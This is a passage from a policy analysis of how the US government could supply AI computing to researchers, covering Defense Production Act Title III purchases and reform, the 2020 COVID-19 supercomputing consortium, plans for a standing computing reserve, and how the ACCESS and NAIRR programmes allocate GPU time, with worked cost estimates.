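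Section 303 also lets the government buy "without regard to the limitations of existing law", which Dodge reads as permission to bypass the normal procurement rules. The clause has several exceptions:

- The government still may not spend more than Congress has appropriated.
- Contracts may run for at most ten years.
- The government generally may not pay more than the market price. It can do so if it could not effectively increase supply more cheaply, or if it needs to secure supplies from overseas.

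So the clause would speed up a purchase but would not normally let the government outbid everyone else.

The purpose of the purchase is a bigger legal problem. Section 303 allows purchases to build up or protect "domestic industrial base capabilities", and only for "Government use or resale". A cloud for federal agencies is government use, but one for university groups may not be, since the government would neither use the chips itself nor resell them. Title III support must also go to "domestic sources", and if that depends on where a company makes its chips, most accelerators would not qualify. The waiver also covers the purpose requirement, so a determined president could probably set that requirement aside, but a court might be less willing to accept a waiver that removes the reason for the power.

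The DPA Fund may carry over no more than $750 million from one fiscal year to the next. Under section 304, this cap excludes money that Congress appropriated during the year and money the government has already committed. The cap therefore limits how much an agency can save for a large cluster, but not how much it can spend in a year.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

H.R. 7688, which would also restrict Title I to emergencies, would make large purchases easier in some ways and harder in others. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would raise the carry-over cap to $2 billion and the threshold from $50 million to $100 million. Above that threshold, the government would have to notify the committees but would no longer need an act of Congress.

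The bill would also abolish the waiver, so every purchase would need the three findings, including the awkward one about cost-effectiveness. A member of the Defense Production Act Committee, a body of senior officials, would make these findings instead of the President. The Treasury Secretary would replace the Defense Secretary as manager of the Fund.

This is probably a good trade for a public cloud. Dodge had asked Congress to raise both limits at least in line with inflation, and the new carry-over cap would go well beyond that. A cloud justified by written findings would also be easier to defend in court than one that relied on a waiver. In June, the House Rules Committee received an amendment to the annual defence bill that would rewrite Title III in a similar way. Section 303 expires on the same date as Title I.

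### What $588 million would buy

Congress appropriated $588 million for the DPA Fund in fiscal 2024, which would buy 19,600 H100s at $30,000 each. But this price dates from 2023 and covers only the chips, which need servers, a network, a building, electricity and staff before anyone can use them.

Khandelwal and colleagues' 2024 comparison gives a rough idea of the other costs. Renting an A100 machine from Amazon for five years cost about 3.25 times as much as buying one. If the same ratio holds for H100s, each would cost about $97,500 over five years, and $588 million would pay for only about 6,000. The rental price includes Amazon's profit, so a well-run public centre should spend less per chip.

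A more recent rental price, from October 2026, is $6.01 per hour for a B200. At that rate, $588 million pays for 98 million GPU-hours, or about 2,200 B200s running continuously for five years. A B200 is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic.

| Calculation | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Share of Amazon's Indiana campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy H100 chips only, at the 2023 price | 19,600 | 19,600 | 3.9% |
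| Run H100s for five years, at Amazon's 2024 ratio | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1.2% |
| Rent B200s for five years, at the October 2026 price | 2,200 | 5,100 | 1.0% |

The last column compares each result with the campus's roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A reasonable planning figure for the public cloud is perhaps 10,000 H100s, a fiftieth of the campus. The largest site in the world already had ten times that planning figure in September 2024, the month Dodge's paper came out.

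A cloud of this size could not compete with the leading AI companies. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and nobody else could use the machine in the meantime. The cloud would be much more useful to academics. The typical researcher in the 2024 survey could use four GPUs for days at a time, whereas this cloud could give 2,500 groups four H100s each for the whole year.

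Even this assumes that the Fund spends its whole appropriation on computing, although it also has to pay for things such as minerals and munitions. The fiscal 2026 appropriation was also smaller. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* puts the Defense Department's $30.4 billion request for fiscal 2027 at nearly 100 times what Congress provided for 2026, which implies a 2026 appropriation of a little over $300 million.

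The $30.4 billion requested for 2027, by contrast, could pay for a public cloud about as large as Amazon's Indiana campus was at the end of 2025. But the largest items in the Congressional Research Service's list are chemicals, strategic materials, and missiles and munitions, and about $30 billion of the total would need a special budget bill. Title III could conceivably fund a big public cloud, but only if Congress votes far more money than it usually does, and in that case Congress could fund the cloud directly.

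### How the government has used Title III in 2026

On 20 April 2026 President Trump issued five determinations under section 303, covering grid equipment, coal, natural gas, petroleum and large-scale energy infrastructure. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they let the Energy Department support these sectors with grants, loans, purchase commitments and equity investments. None covers accelerators, but they could help finance the power stations, transmission lines and transformers that new data centres are waiting for.

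The determinations show that the legal conditions do little to slow a president down. Trump made the required findings, including that section 303 was the most cost-effective option, and also invoked the waiver. The Energy Department could then plan a $425 million programme without a separate act of Congress to lift the $50 million limit.

The money comes from $1 billion that Republicans in Congress had set aside in July 2025 for use under the act. By late October 2026 the Energy Department had announced these uses, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026):

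| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power stations | up to $425 million |
| Oil refineries | up to $150 million |
| A coal export terminal in Oakland, California | up to $75 million |
| Transmission for Virginia and West Virginia | up to $50 million |
| The Constitution gas pipeline to New York | $42 million |

The total is up to $742 million, more than Dodge's whole budget. The money had been announced but not paid, and the department had not yet chosen the refineries. The transmission project should add about 290 megawatts of capacity in two years, over a quarter of what the computing equipment at Amazon's Indiana campus can draw.

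It is unclear how much of the $1 billion is left. The Defense Department also used section 303 to buy $400 million of shares in the mining company MP Materials in 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks some of that may have come from the $1 billion. If all of it did, the commitments would total $1.14 billion, so the department could not pay the maximum for every project.

Roll Call links several of the announcements to Republican candidates in close races. On 19 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced the pipeline money alongside Representative Mike Lawler, whose race the forecaster Inside Elections rated a toss-up. Representative John McGuire, whose seat looked potentially vulnerable, attended the transmission announcement. Vice President JD Vance announced support for a Texas refinery while campaigning for the Republican Senate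 candidate there.

This is good evidence that politicians used the money in their campaigns, but weaker evidence that the campaigns determined who got it. The administration had openly favoured fossil fuels since 2025, and Roll Call does not compare the chosen projects with ones the department rejected. The law clearly left the choice to the administration, because Congress omitted instructions from the $1 billion appropriation to avoid breaking its own budget rules.

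The energy programme also undermines one of Dodge's arguments. Dodge claims that a public cloud would serve the act's aim of promoting renewable energy, for instance by helping find sites for wind farms. Farber (2026) points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the act does contain this aim. But the Federation of American Scientists expects the administration to exclude wind and solar power from the April determinations. If the administration does not fund wind farms under the act, it is unlikely to fund computers that might help plan them.

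### Chips for one user, profits for another

Dodge concedes that buying scarce chips could displace "other important private-sector uses" in the short term, and cites a warning to the Government Accountability Office that a maker of lifesaving medical equipment might lose out. In the long term, Dodge expects new factories to ease the shortage. A better reply is that even 19,600 H100s would be only about 0.1% of the computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. A priority rating could still hurt whichever customer was next in line, but the government could avoid this by leaving out the fourth step and waiting its turn, since a university cloud that will run for five years can usually wait a few months.

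Civilian research is harder to justify as national defence. Dodge shows convincingly that the military needs accelerators, but not that it needs university groups to have them. Dodge also suggests that the risk of cyberattacks on private clouds makes a public one necessary. That risk would support a secure backup for government work, but a public cloud running on the same chips and similar software would not automatically be safer. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have stretched the definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. A public cloud for academics would stretch it further.

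The legal basis would also affect who gets to use the cloud. If a president justified it as a defence purchase, defence agencies would have the strongest claim to its GPU-hours, and researchers could lose theirs whenever an agency needed more. Congress could instead fund the cloud through an ordinary appropriation that reserves a share of the GPU-hours for research.

Oversight under Title III happens mostly after the government has acted. Section 305 requires a report and a briefing to congressional committees within 30 days of each action, with a justification and the financial terms. The Fund's manager reports once a year. These requirements provide a check on spending, but neither calls for an account of who used the machines. Since 2014 the Defense Production Act Committee has had to report only on Title I. H.R. 7688 would extend its reports to Title III and create a public record of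 all actions under the act. It would also bar Title III support for companies in which the President, the Vice President, committee members or their close families hold 20% or more.

Another problem with Dodge's plan is that it is meant to weaken dominant companies but would begin by paying one of them, Nvidia. Dodge cites a report that Nvidia was making a profit of up to 1,000% on each H100. He argues that the government could negotiate a discount, backed by its legal right to use patented inventions without the owner's permission, or even try to make the chips itself. That threat is not very credible, since the government has no factory that could make them. Buying from several suppliers is more realistic, and Dodge allows for "equivalent chips".

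The objection matters less if the main concern is the market for cloud services. The government would still pay Nvidia once for the hardware, but researchers would no longer have to pay Amazon, Google or Microsoft for each hour of computing. But with 10,000 H100s, the public cloud would be too small to lower those companies' prices.

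## The COVID-19 computing consortium and plans for a standing reserve

In March 2020 the owners of many of the world's fastest computers agreed to give pandemic researchers free computing time. The US government helped organise this, but did not use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel anyone. It later drew up plans for a permanent version, a National Strategic Computing Reserve whose members would promise capacity before an emergency began. Five years after the government published those plans, the reserve does not appear to be operating.

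### How the consortium worked

IBM took the idea to the White House on 17 March 2020, and President Trump announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium five days later. That left no time to negotiate contracts, so members accepted a simple statement of intent, as the organisers recount in Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*. Under it, members would provide machines and expertise free of charge, take part at their own risk, and not hold each other liable.

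The founders included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA and the Department of Energy, whose laboratories ran the two most powerful supercomputers in the world. Together the first members offered over 300 petaflops (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). In April, Nextgov's *White House Expands Coronavirus-Focused Supercomputing Consortium* (2020) counted 30 supercomputers and more than 400 petaflops. By July, Japan's Fugaku, then the world's fastest supercomputer, had joined, according to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020). The consortium eventually had 43 members with over 600 petaflops and more than 50,000 GPUs.

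These totals overstate the capacity pandemic researchers received, because they count whole machines on which members offered only some time. They are also small by 2026 standards. Supercomputer ratings usually count 64-bit arithmetic, and an H100 peaks at about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. At that rate, 600 petaflops is roughly 9,000 H100s, less than half the 20,000 accelerators in the earlier example of a rated order.

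Researchers applied through XSEDE, a National Science Foundation (NSF) project that already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year for time on academic machines. A scientific panel judged each proposal on its potential benefit to the COVID-19 response, its feasibility, the team's experience, how much computing time it required and whether it needed a supercomputer. A second panel, with members from the organisations that owned the machines, then matched each approved project to a suitable machine. Researchers could ask for one they already knew. The host then gave them an account under its own rules, which typically took a day or two.

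The first proposal arrived on 24 March and the first project started on 26 March, nine days after IBM approached the White House. The organisers give much of the credit to XSEDE, because they could borrow its working application system rather than build one. In Europe, PRACE, a partnership that shared supercomputers among researchers, opened its own fast-track call for COVID-19 projects. According to Medical Xpress (2021), PRACE had planned the idea long before the pandemic.

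### Results and shortcomings

The consortium's panels reviewed over 200 proposals and supported more than 115 projects. By the end of 2021 these had produced over 70 publications, datasets and other products. A team in Tennessee identified three approved drug compounds that made live coronavirus less infectious. Researchers at Duke University simulated the air flow in a ventilator shared by patients with different lungs, and used the results to apply for emergency authorisation.

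It is hard to tell how much of this the consortium caused, because several members had already begun separately offering computing time to COVID-19 researchers. Brase and colleagues describe the consortium's direct, near-term effect on the pandemic as mixed, and say that projects involving patients did worst. Groups studying patients had less experience with supercomputers, struggled to get medical data, and had few links to the people running the pandemic response. The organisers regret not involving the National Institutes of Health, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention earlier.

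Without contracts setting rules on intellectual property, the consortium could only support work that researchers would publish openly, which probably put off companies developing treatments. It also never connected its members' machines to a common accounting system, so it lacked good data on how much time projects used, and nobody can say with much confidence how much capacity the members moved.

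The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the federal plan for a permanent reserve, acknowledges that diverting machines and staff to COVID-19 work delayed other researchers' projects.

### Making room on a running machine

Supercomputers are normally busy with other jobs. Operators tend to tune them to complete as many jobs as possible, and an urgent job can wait hours or even days in the queue, according to *HPC for Urgent Decision-Making* (2022), a white paper from the European supercomputing association ETP4HPC.

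During hurricanes, storm-surge forecasters use university supercomputers to run ADCIRC, a program that simulates how wind and air pressure push the sea over a coastline. The US National Hurricane Center issues a full forecast every six hours. An automated system downloads the new storm track, prepares the simulation and submits it. The results need to arrive within six hours, because by then a newer forecast will have replaced the one the simulation used.

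One solution is to reserve some nodes, the individual computers in a cluster, and keep them empty. Suppose a centre reserves 100 nodes for the Atlantic hurricane season, which lasts 183 days from June to November, for a total of 439,200 node-hours. If storms threaten the coast on 10 days, and forecasters run four two-hour simulations on each of those days using all 100 nodes, they use 8,000 node-hours, less than 2% of the reserved time.

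The centre wastes less if it waits until a storm forms. Its scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to nodes, can then hold back any job that would still be running when the forecasters need the nodes. If the centre lets jobs run for up to 48 hours, the scheduler needs 48 hours' notice to clear the nodes without stopping anyone's work. Hurricanes usually come with that much warning, but earthquakes come with none. A team that wants to map an earthquake's likely damage within an hour therefore needs empty nodes or has to interrupt other people's jobs.

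An interrupted job can resume later if the program first saves its state, meaning everything it needs to continue, to disk. For a job on 1,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the saved state would be at most 80 terabytes, which a storage system writing 500 gigabytes per second could save in under three minutes. But many programs can only resume from their last routine save. If a job saves every two hours, a sudden interruption loses an hour of work on average, or 1,000 GPU-hours for a job of this size. A program that cannot save its state has to start again.

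Moving data can take longer than clearing the machine of other jobs. Copying 100 terabytes over a 10-gigabit link takes about 22 hours at full speed. Storm-surge forecasters avoid most of this delay by installing their program and a detailed model of the coast in advance, so they need to send little more than the new storm track. NSF's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, a set of slides on the consortium's lessons, likewise recommends putting data, software and data-sharing agreements in place beforehand.

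A centre can compensate displaced users by returning their lost hours or extending their awards. But on a busy machine, returning hours to one user makes others wait later, and it does not help a researcher who has missed a deadline. ETP4HPC suggests running separate clusters for conventional jobs and for work that needs quick access. This would reduce interruptions, but somebody has to pay for the second cluster.

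### The 2021 blueprint for a reserve

The blueprint would turn the consortium into a permanent organisation with three main parts. Resource providers in government, universities and industry would supply machines, data and expert staff. Researchers would submit proposals, as in 2020. A programme office would recruit members, match projects to machines and hold at least one exercise a year.

The plan does not specify which emergencies should activate the reserve. The programme office would write criteria for starting and stopping, and could request activation in a crisis nobody had foreseen. A separate federal body would approve the activation and the rules for sharing the machines. This separation is sensible because an office that exists to run a reserve has a reason to use it.

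Members would sign standby agreements covering how quickly they must provide capacity and how the government pays them. For centres with federal funding, the blueprint suggests that the government buy extra capacity, which the centres would use for their normal work until an emergency. In return, the centres would have to give up a much larger share of their machines when the reserve needed it. The blueprint estimates that 20% extra capacity would be needed, citing similar arrangements at federal agencies.

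Suppose a centre has 10,000 accelerators and the government pays for another 2,000. If the reserve then takes half of the 12,000, the centre's ordinary users have 6,000 left, 4,000 fewer than before. The extra 20% reduces displacement but does not prevent it, and it compensates users with more capacity in normal years. It is also the expensive part of the plan, because it would cost 20% of what an agency invests in computing resources, while the programme office and the software linking the machines would cost only $2 million a year each.

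The blueprint compares the reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which American airlines promise aircraft to the military. The airlines fly their normal routes until the military calls on them, and then have 24 to 48 hours to make the aircraft ready. They keep their own crews, and the military pays for the flights. In return for the promise, they get access to the Pentagon's peacetime transport business. The government has activated the fleet three times, for the Gulf War, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan.

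Peacetime business could also be an effective incentive for cloud companies, because the government is already a large customer. But a developer who loses a connected cluster may not find another, whereas an airline can usually rebook stranded passengers. Cloud companies also showed little interest in the reserve at first. When the White House asked for ideas in December 2020, it received seven responses, and none came from Amazon, Google or Microsoft individually.

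### What became of the reserve

The government set up a pilot programme office, whose members include the Department of Energy, the Defense Department and NSF. On 21 August 2024 it brought together 20 experts, mostly from government, to discuss how a reserve would respond to a huge leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. Cohen and Patel's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (2024) describes the reserve as "not yet an operational entity".

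Participants had not decided what the reserve was for. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, and the group agreed that the reserve should not respond to all of them. They also had not decided whether it should help with immediate operations, such as planning evacuation routes, or only with research.

The main obstacle was legal authority. Cohen and Patel's participants thought that agencies could solve the technical problems of sharing machines fairly quickly, but that getting permission to share them could take months and might need action by Congress or the President. Before the pandemic, a technologist had similarly told HPCwire (2019) that the policy side of urgent computing was at least as challenging as the technical side. The consortium had started within days, but the participants pointed out that it relied on volunteers in an extraordinary situation, and a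 permanent organisation could not count on that.

In June 2025, the *DECIDE Workshop Report* (Arthur, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) still found a "clear need to create and establish" the reserve. The workshop, which brought together researchers, officials and companies in March 2025, is the latest activity listed on the programme office's page at NITRD, the federal body that coordinates computing research.

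### The Action Plan's call for priority access

The Trump administration proposed a military version in July 2025. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for agreements between the Defense Department and computing companies that would "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". A policy document cannot give the government a right to a company's machines, so Breaking Defense, which wrote that the plan "wants" the department to get priority, is more accurate than Defense One (2025), which reported that the plan "grants" the military this access.

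No agreement with such a clause appears to be public as of early December 2026, though one may exist in secret or in the unpublished terms of a larger contract. The closest public deals are the agreements the Pentagon signed in May 2026 with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. According to DW, these are meant to deploy the companies' AI on classified networks. Oracle announced a similar agreement to provide secure infrastructure. Machines already cleared for classified work would be useful in a war, but clearing them is different from promising to move the military ahead of other customers.

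The Pentagon has a good opportunity to ask for that promise. Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* that the department is preparing a successor to its $9 billion cloud contract and wants to admit companies beyond the four largest providers. It could make standby capacity a condition of entry, as the air fleet program does with airlines.

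SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, has proposed a "Strategic Compute Reserve" modelled on the air fleet. In peacetime, the government would negotiate access to commercial data centres and certify their security, so that they could switch to classified work in a war. SCSP points out that the military's daily use of AI models rose by 4,425% during Operation Epic Fury, to a peak of 20 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models process).

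Despite that growth, the peak of 20 billion tokens probably needed little hardware. If the model used 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, the peak would take 4 × 10²¹ operations. About 460 H100s could do that in a day at a tenth of full speed. A war with China, the case SCSP has in mind, could need far more. In Ma (2026), *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, the retired general David Deptula warns that a wartime shortage of compute would be "catastrophic". But the peak in one operation is weak evidence of how large a reserve should be.

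OpenAI would prefer the government to have its own machines. In a May 2026 letter to congressional leaders, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked for a "dedicated, ready supply" of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff, and compared this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the proposal, since the machines would run models like its own. The comparison is also flawed, because oil keeps for decades, while unused GPU time can't be saved and chips soon become outdated. Dedicated machines make more sense if agencies have enough daily work to keep them busy, but then an emergency would displace that work.

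### Voluntary agreements under the DPA

Companies in a shared reserve would have to tell each other how much capacity they had free and agree who would take which job. Such talks between competitors could count as collusion under antitrust law. The 2020 consortium's members declared that they did not intend to restrict one another, perhaps because of this risk.

Section 708 of the DPA offers a way around the problem. Once the President, or an official with delegated power, finds a threat to national defence or to preparedness for it, the government can bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials run the meetings and keep records, and the agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

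A company that follows the agreement has a defence if someone sues or prosecutes it under antitrust law. It also has a defence if a customer sues for breach of contract and carrying out the agreement in an emergency was the main cause of the breach. Section 708 remains in force even when Title I lapses.

FEMA used the provision in August 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment, and in June 2026 the government used it for munitions. Weapons makers often depend on the same few suppliers, so they may be able to raise production faster by coordinating orders than by outbidding each other. Cloud companies are in a similar position when they compete for chips and transformers. But a voluntary agreement only permits companies to cooperate and doesn't require any of them to join or give up a cluster.

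### Advance contracts compared with compulsion

Compelling a supplier can be faster than negotiating a standby agreement, which can take months. In an emergency, a supplier may have as little as six hours to answer a rated order. But a standby agreement lets the parties install software, move data, approve users and practise clearing the machine before the emergency begins. An agency that relies on a rated order may get priority within hours and then spend days preparing the cluster for use.

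At October's price of $6.01 per GPU-hour, keeping 20,000 B200s idle on standby would cost about $1.05 billion a year, four times the price of the 90-day rated order for the same number. The government could reduce this cost by letting the cloud company rent the chips at a discount to customers who accept interruption, as cloud companies already do with some of their capacity. If the discount were 30% and the government made up the difference, it would pay about $316 million a year.

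Even then, the government would spend more in a single year without an emergency than the $260 million that the 90-day rated order would cost during one. But the rated order is cheap for the government partly because displaced customers bear their own losses. Under the standby arrangement, those customers receive a discount every year for taking the risk.

They have also agreed to it. The cloud company consents to a standby agreement, but its ordinary customers have consented to interruption only if their own contracts allow it. If the company breaks those contracts to honour an unrated standby agreement, it lacks the immunity that section 707 gives for complying with a DPA order. It could get narrower protection through a section 708 agreement. If Title I is in force when the emergency starts, it could instead ask the agency to place a rated order.

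## ACCESS and NAIRR: how US researchers get machine time

XSEDE, the project whose application system let the COVID-19 consortium start within days, ended in 2022. NSF replaced it with ACCESS, which allocates time on academic supercomputers for research in any field. Since January 2024, NSF has also led a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers AI researchers time on many of the same machines and services donated by companies.

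Both programmes depend on resource providers, and one machine often serves both. Most computing time on DeltaAI, a cluster that NCSA runs at the University of Illinois, goes to ACCESS projects. Smaller portions go to NAIRR and to the university's own researchers, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations*.

### Who can use ACCESS

The leader of an ACCESS project must work or study at a US organisation and be at least a graduate student. Researchers without a grant can have only one project, while those with several grants can have one for each. Company researchers can apply if they are willing to publish. Teams may add colleagues abroad, unless those colleagues have ties to organisations on US government restriction lists.

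ACCESS tightened these rules after NSF issued a notice on research security in July 2025. Retired, self-employed and other unaffiliated researchers can no longer use the machines.

From its launch in September 2022 to June 2026, ACCESS served 58,952 users at 2,082 institutions, according to ACCESS's *Impact* (2026).

### Larger awards need more evidence

ACCESS makes most awards in credits, which teams can exchange for time on whichever machine suits them. ACCESS's *Use credits* sets a limit for each size of award. The table converts these limits into hours on DeltaAI's H100s at 7 GPU-hours per 1,000 credits, the rate in the University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program*.

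| Award | Credit limit | GPU-hours on DeltaAI | Written case | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | 2,800 | A paragraph | Resource providers |
| Discover | 1.5 million | 10,500 | One page | Resource providers |
| Accelerate | 3 million | 21,000 | Three pages | Panel and resource providers |
| Maximize | None (awarded as time on named machines) | No fixed limit | Up to ten pages, plus performance data | Panel and resource providers, twice a year |

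For the two smallest awards, resource providers check little more than whether the project suits their machines. An Accelerate panel also wants an estimate of the hours needed, with supporting data. Maximize applicants have to time their own software, preferably on the machine they are requesting, and show how well it runs as they add processors. ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* warns that the panel may reject a proposal that lacks these timings or a description of the other computers the team can use. Reviewers do not judge the science again if a funder has already reviewed it.

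The next Maximize window opens on 15 December 2026 and closes on 31 January, for awards that start in April.

It makes sense to review small requests lightly. At October's price for the faster B200, 2,800 GPU-hours would cost about $17,000, so having a panel of professors debate each Explore request would waste their time. A million GPU-hours would cost $6 million.

### From application to GPU-hours

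Suppose a team at a small college wants to train a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that this would take four A100s 170 days, or 16,320 GPU-hours. Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI* counts an H100-hour as roughly two A100-hours, so the team would need about 8,160 GPU-hours on DeltaAI. That is about 1.17 million credits, which is within the limit for a Discover award.

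1. The team submits a one-page description and the leader's CV. The median wait for a decision is less than a day.
2. ACCESS issues half the limit, or 750,000 credits.
3. The team asks to exchange these for 5,250 GPU-hours. The resource provider can approve the exchange, reduce it, or refuse it if the machine is too busy or unsuitable.
4. The team trains on four H100s for about 55 days, which gets it 64% of the way through.
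5. It submits a progress report of up to three pages and receives the other 750,000 credits. Finishing the run takes another 2,910 GPU-hours, which leaves 2,340 for testing the model.

The team should send its report well before day 55, or the run will stop while it waits. Getting started is quick, though. In *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* (2026), Stephen Deems, who used to lead ACCESS's award process, puts the typical time from request to first use at about nine days.

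Teams usually justify an exchange with a short calculation. Astronomers at the Zwicky Transient Facility asked for 5,000 GPU-hours to analyse about 56 million light curves, which record how an object's brightness changes over time. Analysing each light curve would take a quarter of a second, or about 3,900 hours in total, and the astronomers explained that some would need extra memory.

Exchange rates differ between machines because providers can change their own. A credit is worth roughly one core-hour, an hour on one core of an ordinary processor, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. In November 2024, Purdue University lowered the rate for ordinary processors on its Anvil machine to exactly one credit per core-hour (Jin 2024). GPUs require far more credits. On Indiana University's Jetstream2, a virtual machine with half an A100 requires 32 credits an hour, so 1,000 credits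 provide the equivalent of about 16 A100-hours. That is worth about 8 H100-hours, close to the 7 that the same credits provide on DeltaAI, so the college team would gain little by looking for a better rate.

Deems reports that ACCESS approves 91% of projects. This figure overstates how easily teams get GPUs, because approval gives a team credits, and a provider can still refuse to exchange them for GPU time. ACCESS does not seem to publish how often providers refuse.

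### How NAIRR began

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress asked for a task force, led by NSF and the White House science office, to study a shared National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Its final report, in January 2023, proposed that an independent organisation run NAIRR day to day, supervised by NSF and other agencies. Researchers would use computers, data and software from many providers through a single portal. The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

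Congress did not provide that money. Instead, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which also required companies to report large clusters, gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot. NSF launched it in January 2024, mostly with machines it already funded and contributions from other agencies and companies. President Trump kept NAIRR when he revoked the order, and his 2025 AI Action Plan called for making it permanent.

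The first 35 projects received time in May 2024. According to NCSA, 27 used NSF-funded machines and eight used the Energy Department's. The projects included work on detecting deepfakes and on medical diagnosis.

### How a team applies to NAIRR

NAIRR only accepts work that involves AI. As with ACCESS, the team must be based at an eligible US organisation and share its results openly. There are four types of award:

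- **Research awards** last up to 12 months and require a proposal of up to three pages.
- **Classroom awards** cover university courses and short training.
- **Start-up awards** give a small amount of time on one resource for up to three months. NAIRR decides within two weeks.
- **Deep partnerships** let a team work closely with a company, on terms that differ from one company to the next.

At least two reviewers read each research proposal. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a set of training slides for applicants, lists six criteria. Reviewers consider whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the team is ready to start, and whether the method is feasible. They also look at the team's need for NAIRR's resources, its experience, and its estimate of the hours required.

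The estimate is a common weak point. In one of the slides' examples, a team asks for 18,000 node-hours on Lonestar6, a machine in Texas with four A100s in each node. That is 72,000 GPU-hours, enough to occupy all 48 of the A100s that Lonestar6 offers through NAIRR for two months. But the team justifies the request with earlier experiments that took 1,000 or 2,000 GPU-hours each, and never says how many experiments it plans. In a better example, a team starts from a measured 500 GPU-hours per training run and multiplies that by the number of runs in each task. Half of the 200 runs would use GPUs, for a total of 50,000 GPU-hours, and the other half would use a different type of chip.

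Even good estimates can contain mistakes. Michael and Middelkoop also give an excellent rating to a request for 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month from an OpenAI model. At the request's prices of $5 and $15 per million, the tokens would cost $1,375 a month, but the request lists the total as $1,335.

After review, a committee with a representative from every resource provider assigns successful projects to machines. It can assign a different machine or fewer hours than a team requested. If the requested machine is full, the committee tries to move the project to another, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Teams that want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies that provide resources.

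Deems estimates that a NAIRR research award takes six to eight weeks, while Michael and Middelkoop allow up to three months, plus one to three weeks to set up accounts. ACCESS is much faster for a team that needs a few thousand GPU-hours, and most of its machines are also in NAIRR. NAIRR is more useful for a team that wants unusual chips or a company's models.

### What the $35 million pays for

On 1 September 2026 NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would set up a NAIRR Operations Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. Reports differ on the budget, but Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* put it at $35 million a year for up to five years, a total of $175 million.

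NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offered one award of up to $35 million over up to five years. The San Diego centre's announcement, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), also describes $35 million over five years, which gives the centre about $7 million a year.

NSF's terms bar the centre from buying or running the computers that researchers use, including accelerators, and from running competitions to choose new ones. Its job is to build the national portal, coordinate resource providers, train and support users, and plan how to take over the pilot's work. It must also set up a forum in which users elect their own chair and board. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

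The centre resembles the independent operator that the task force wanted, but its $35 million budget is just over 1% of what the task force estimated for the whole resource. The rest of the money has to come from NSF's other programmes, other agencies and donors.

### Demand and supply

Bruch reports that the NAIRR pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counts "over 800 research projects" since 2024. The two figures are compatible because Bruch's includes educators, but NSF's announcement does not confirm 900 research teams. The total has roughly doubled since September 2025, when NSF counted over 400 teams.

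NSF does not seem to have published how many teams have applied to NAIRR, what share succeeded, or how many GPU-hours the successful teams received. The best evidence of demand comes from *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a non-profit partner in the pilot. It reports that researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours by early 2025.

The federally funded clusters that Michael and Middelkoop list had about 3,460 GPUs in September 2025, many of them old. If these GPUs ran every hour of the year, they could supply about 30 million GPU-hours, less than a third of what researchers had requested.

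This comparison probably exaggerates the shortage. In 2024 the pilot also offered time on Summit, an Energy Department supercomputer with about 27,500 GPUs, but only to applicants who needed at least a fifth of the machine. Using a fifth of Summit for one month takes about 4 million GPU-hours, so 25 such requests would account for the whole 100 million. By September 2025 the pilot no longer listed Summit.

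In a round for large awards that closed in September 2024, ACCESS awarded 90 projects more than 4 million GPU-hours and nearly 1.6 billion hours on ordinary processors (ACCESS, 2024). The average project received 90% of what it had asked for, and some capacity was left over. The announcement does not separate GPUs from ordinary processors here, so most of that spare capacity may have been on ordinary processors.

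Canada's figures separate ordinary computing time from GPU time. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received 702 projects in its 2025 competition and awarded 84% of the ordinary computing time requested, but only 31% of the GPU time.

### An average award and a training run

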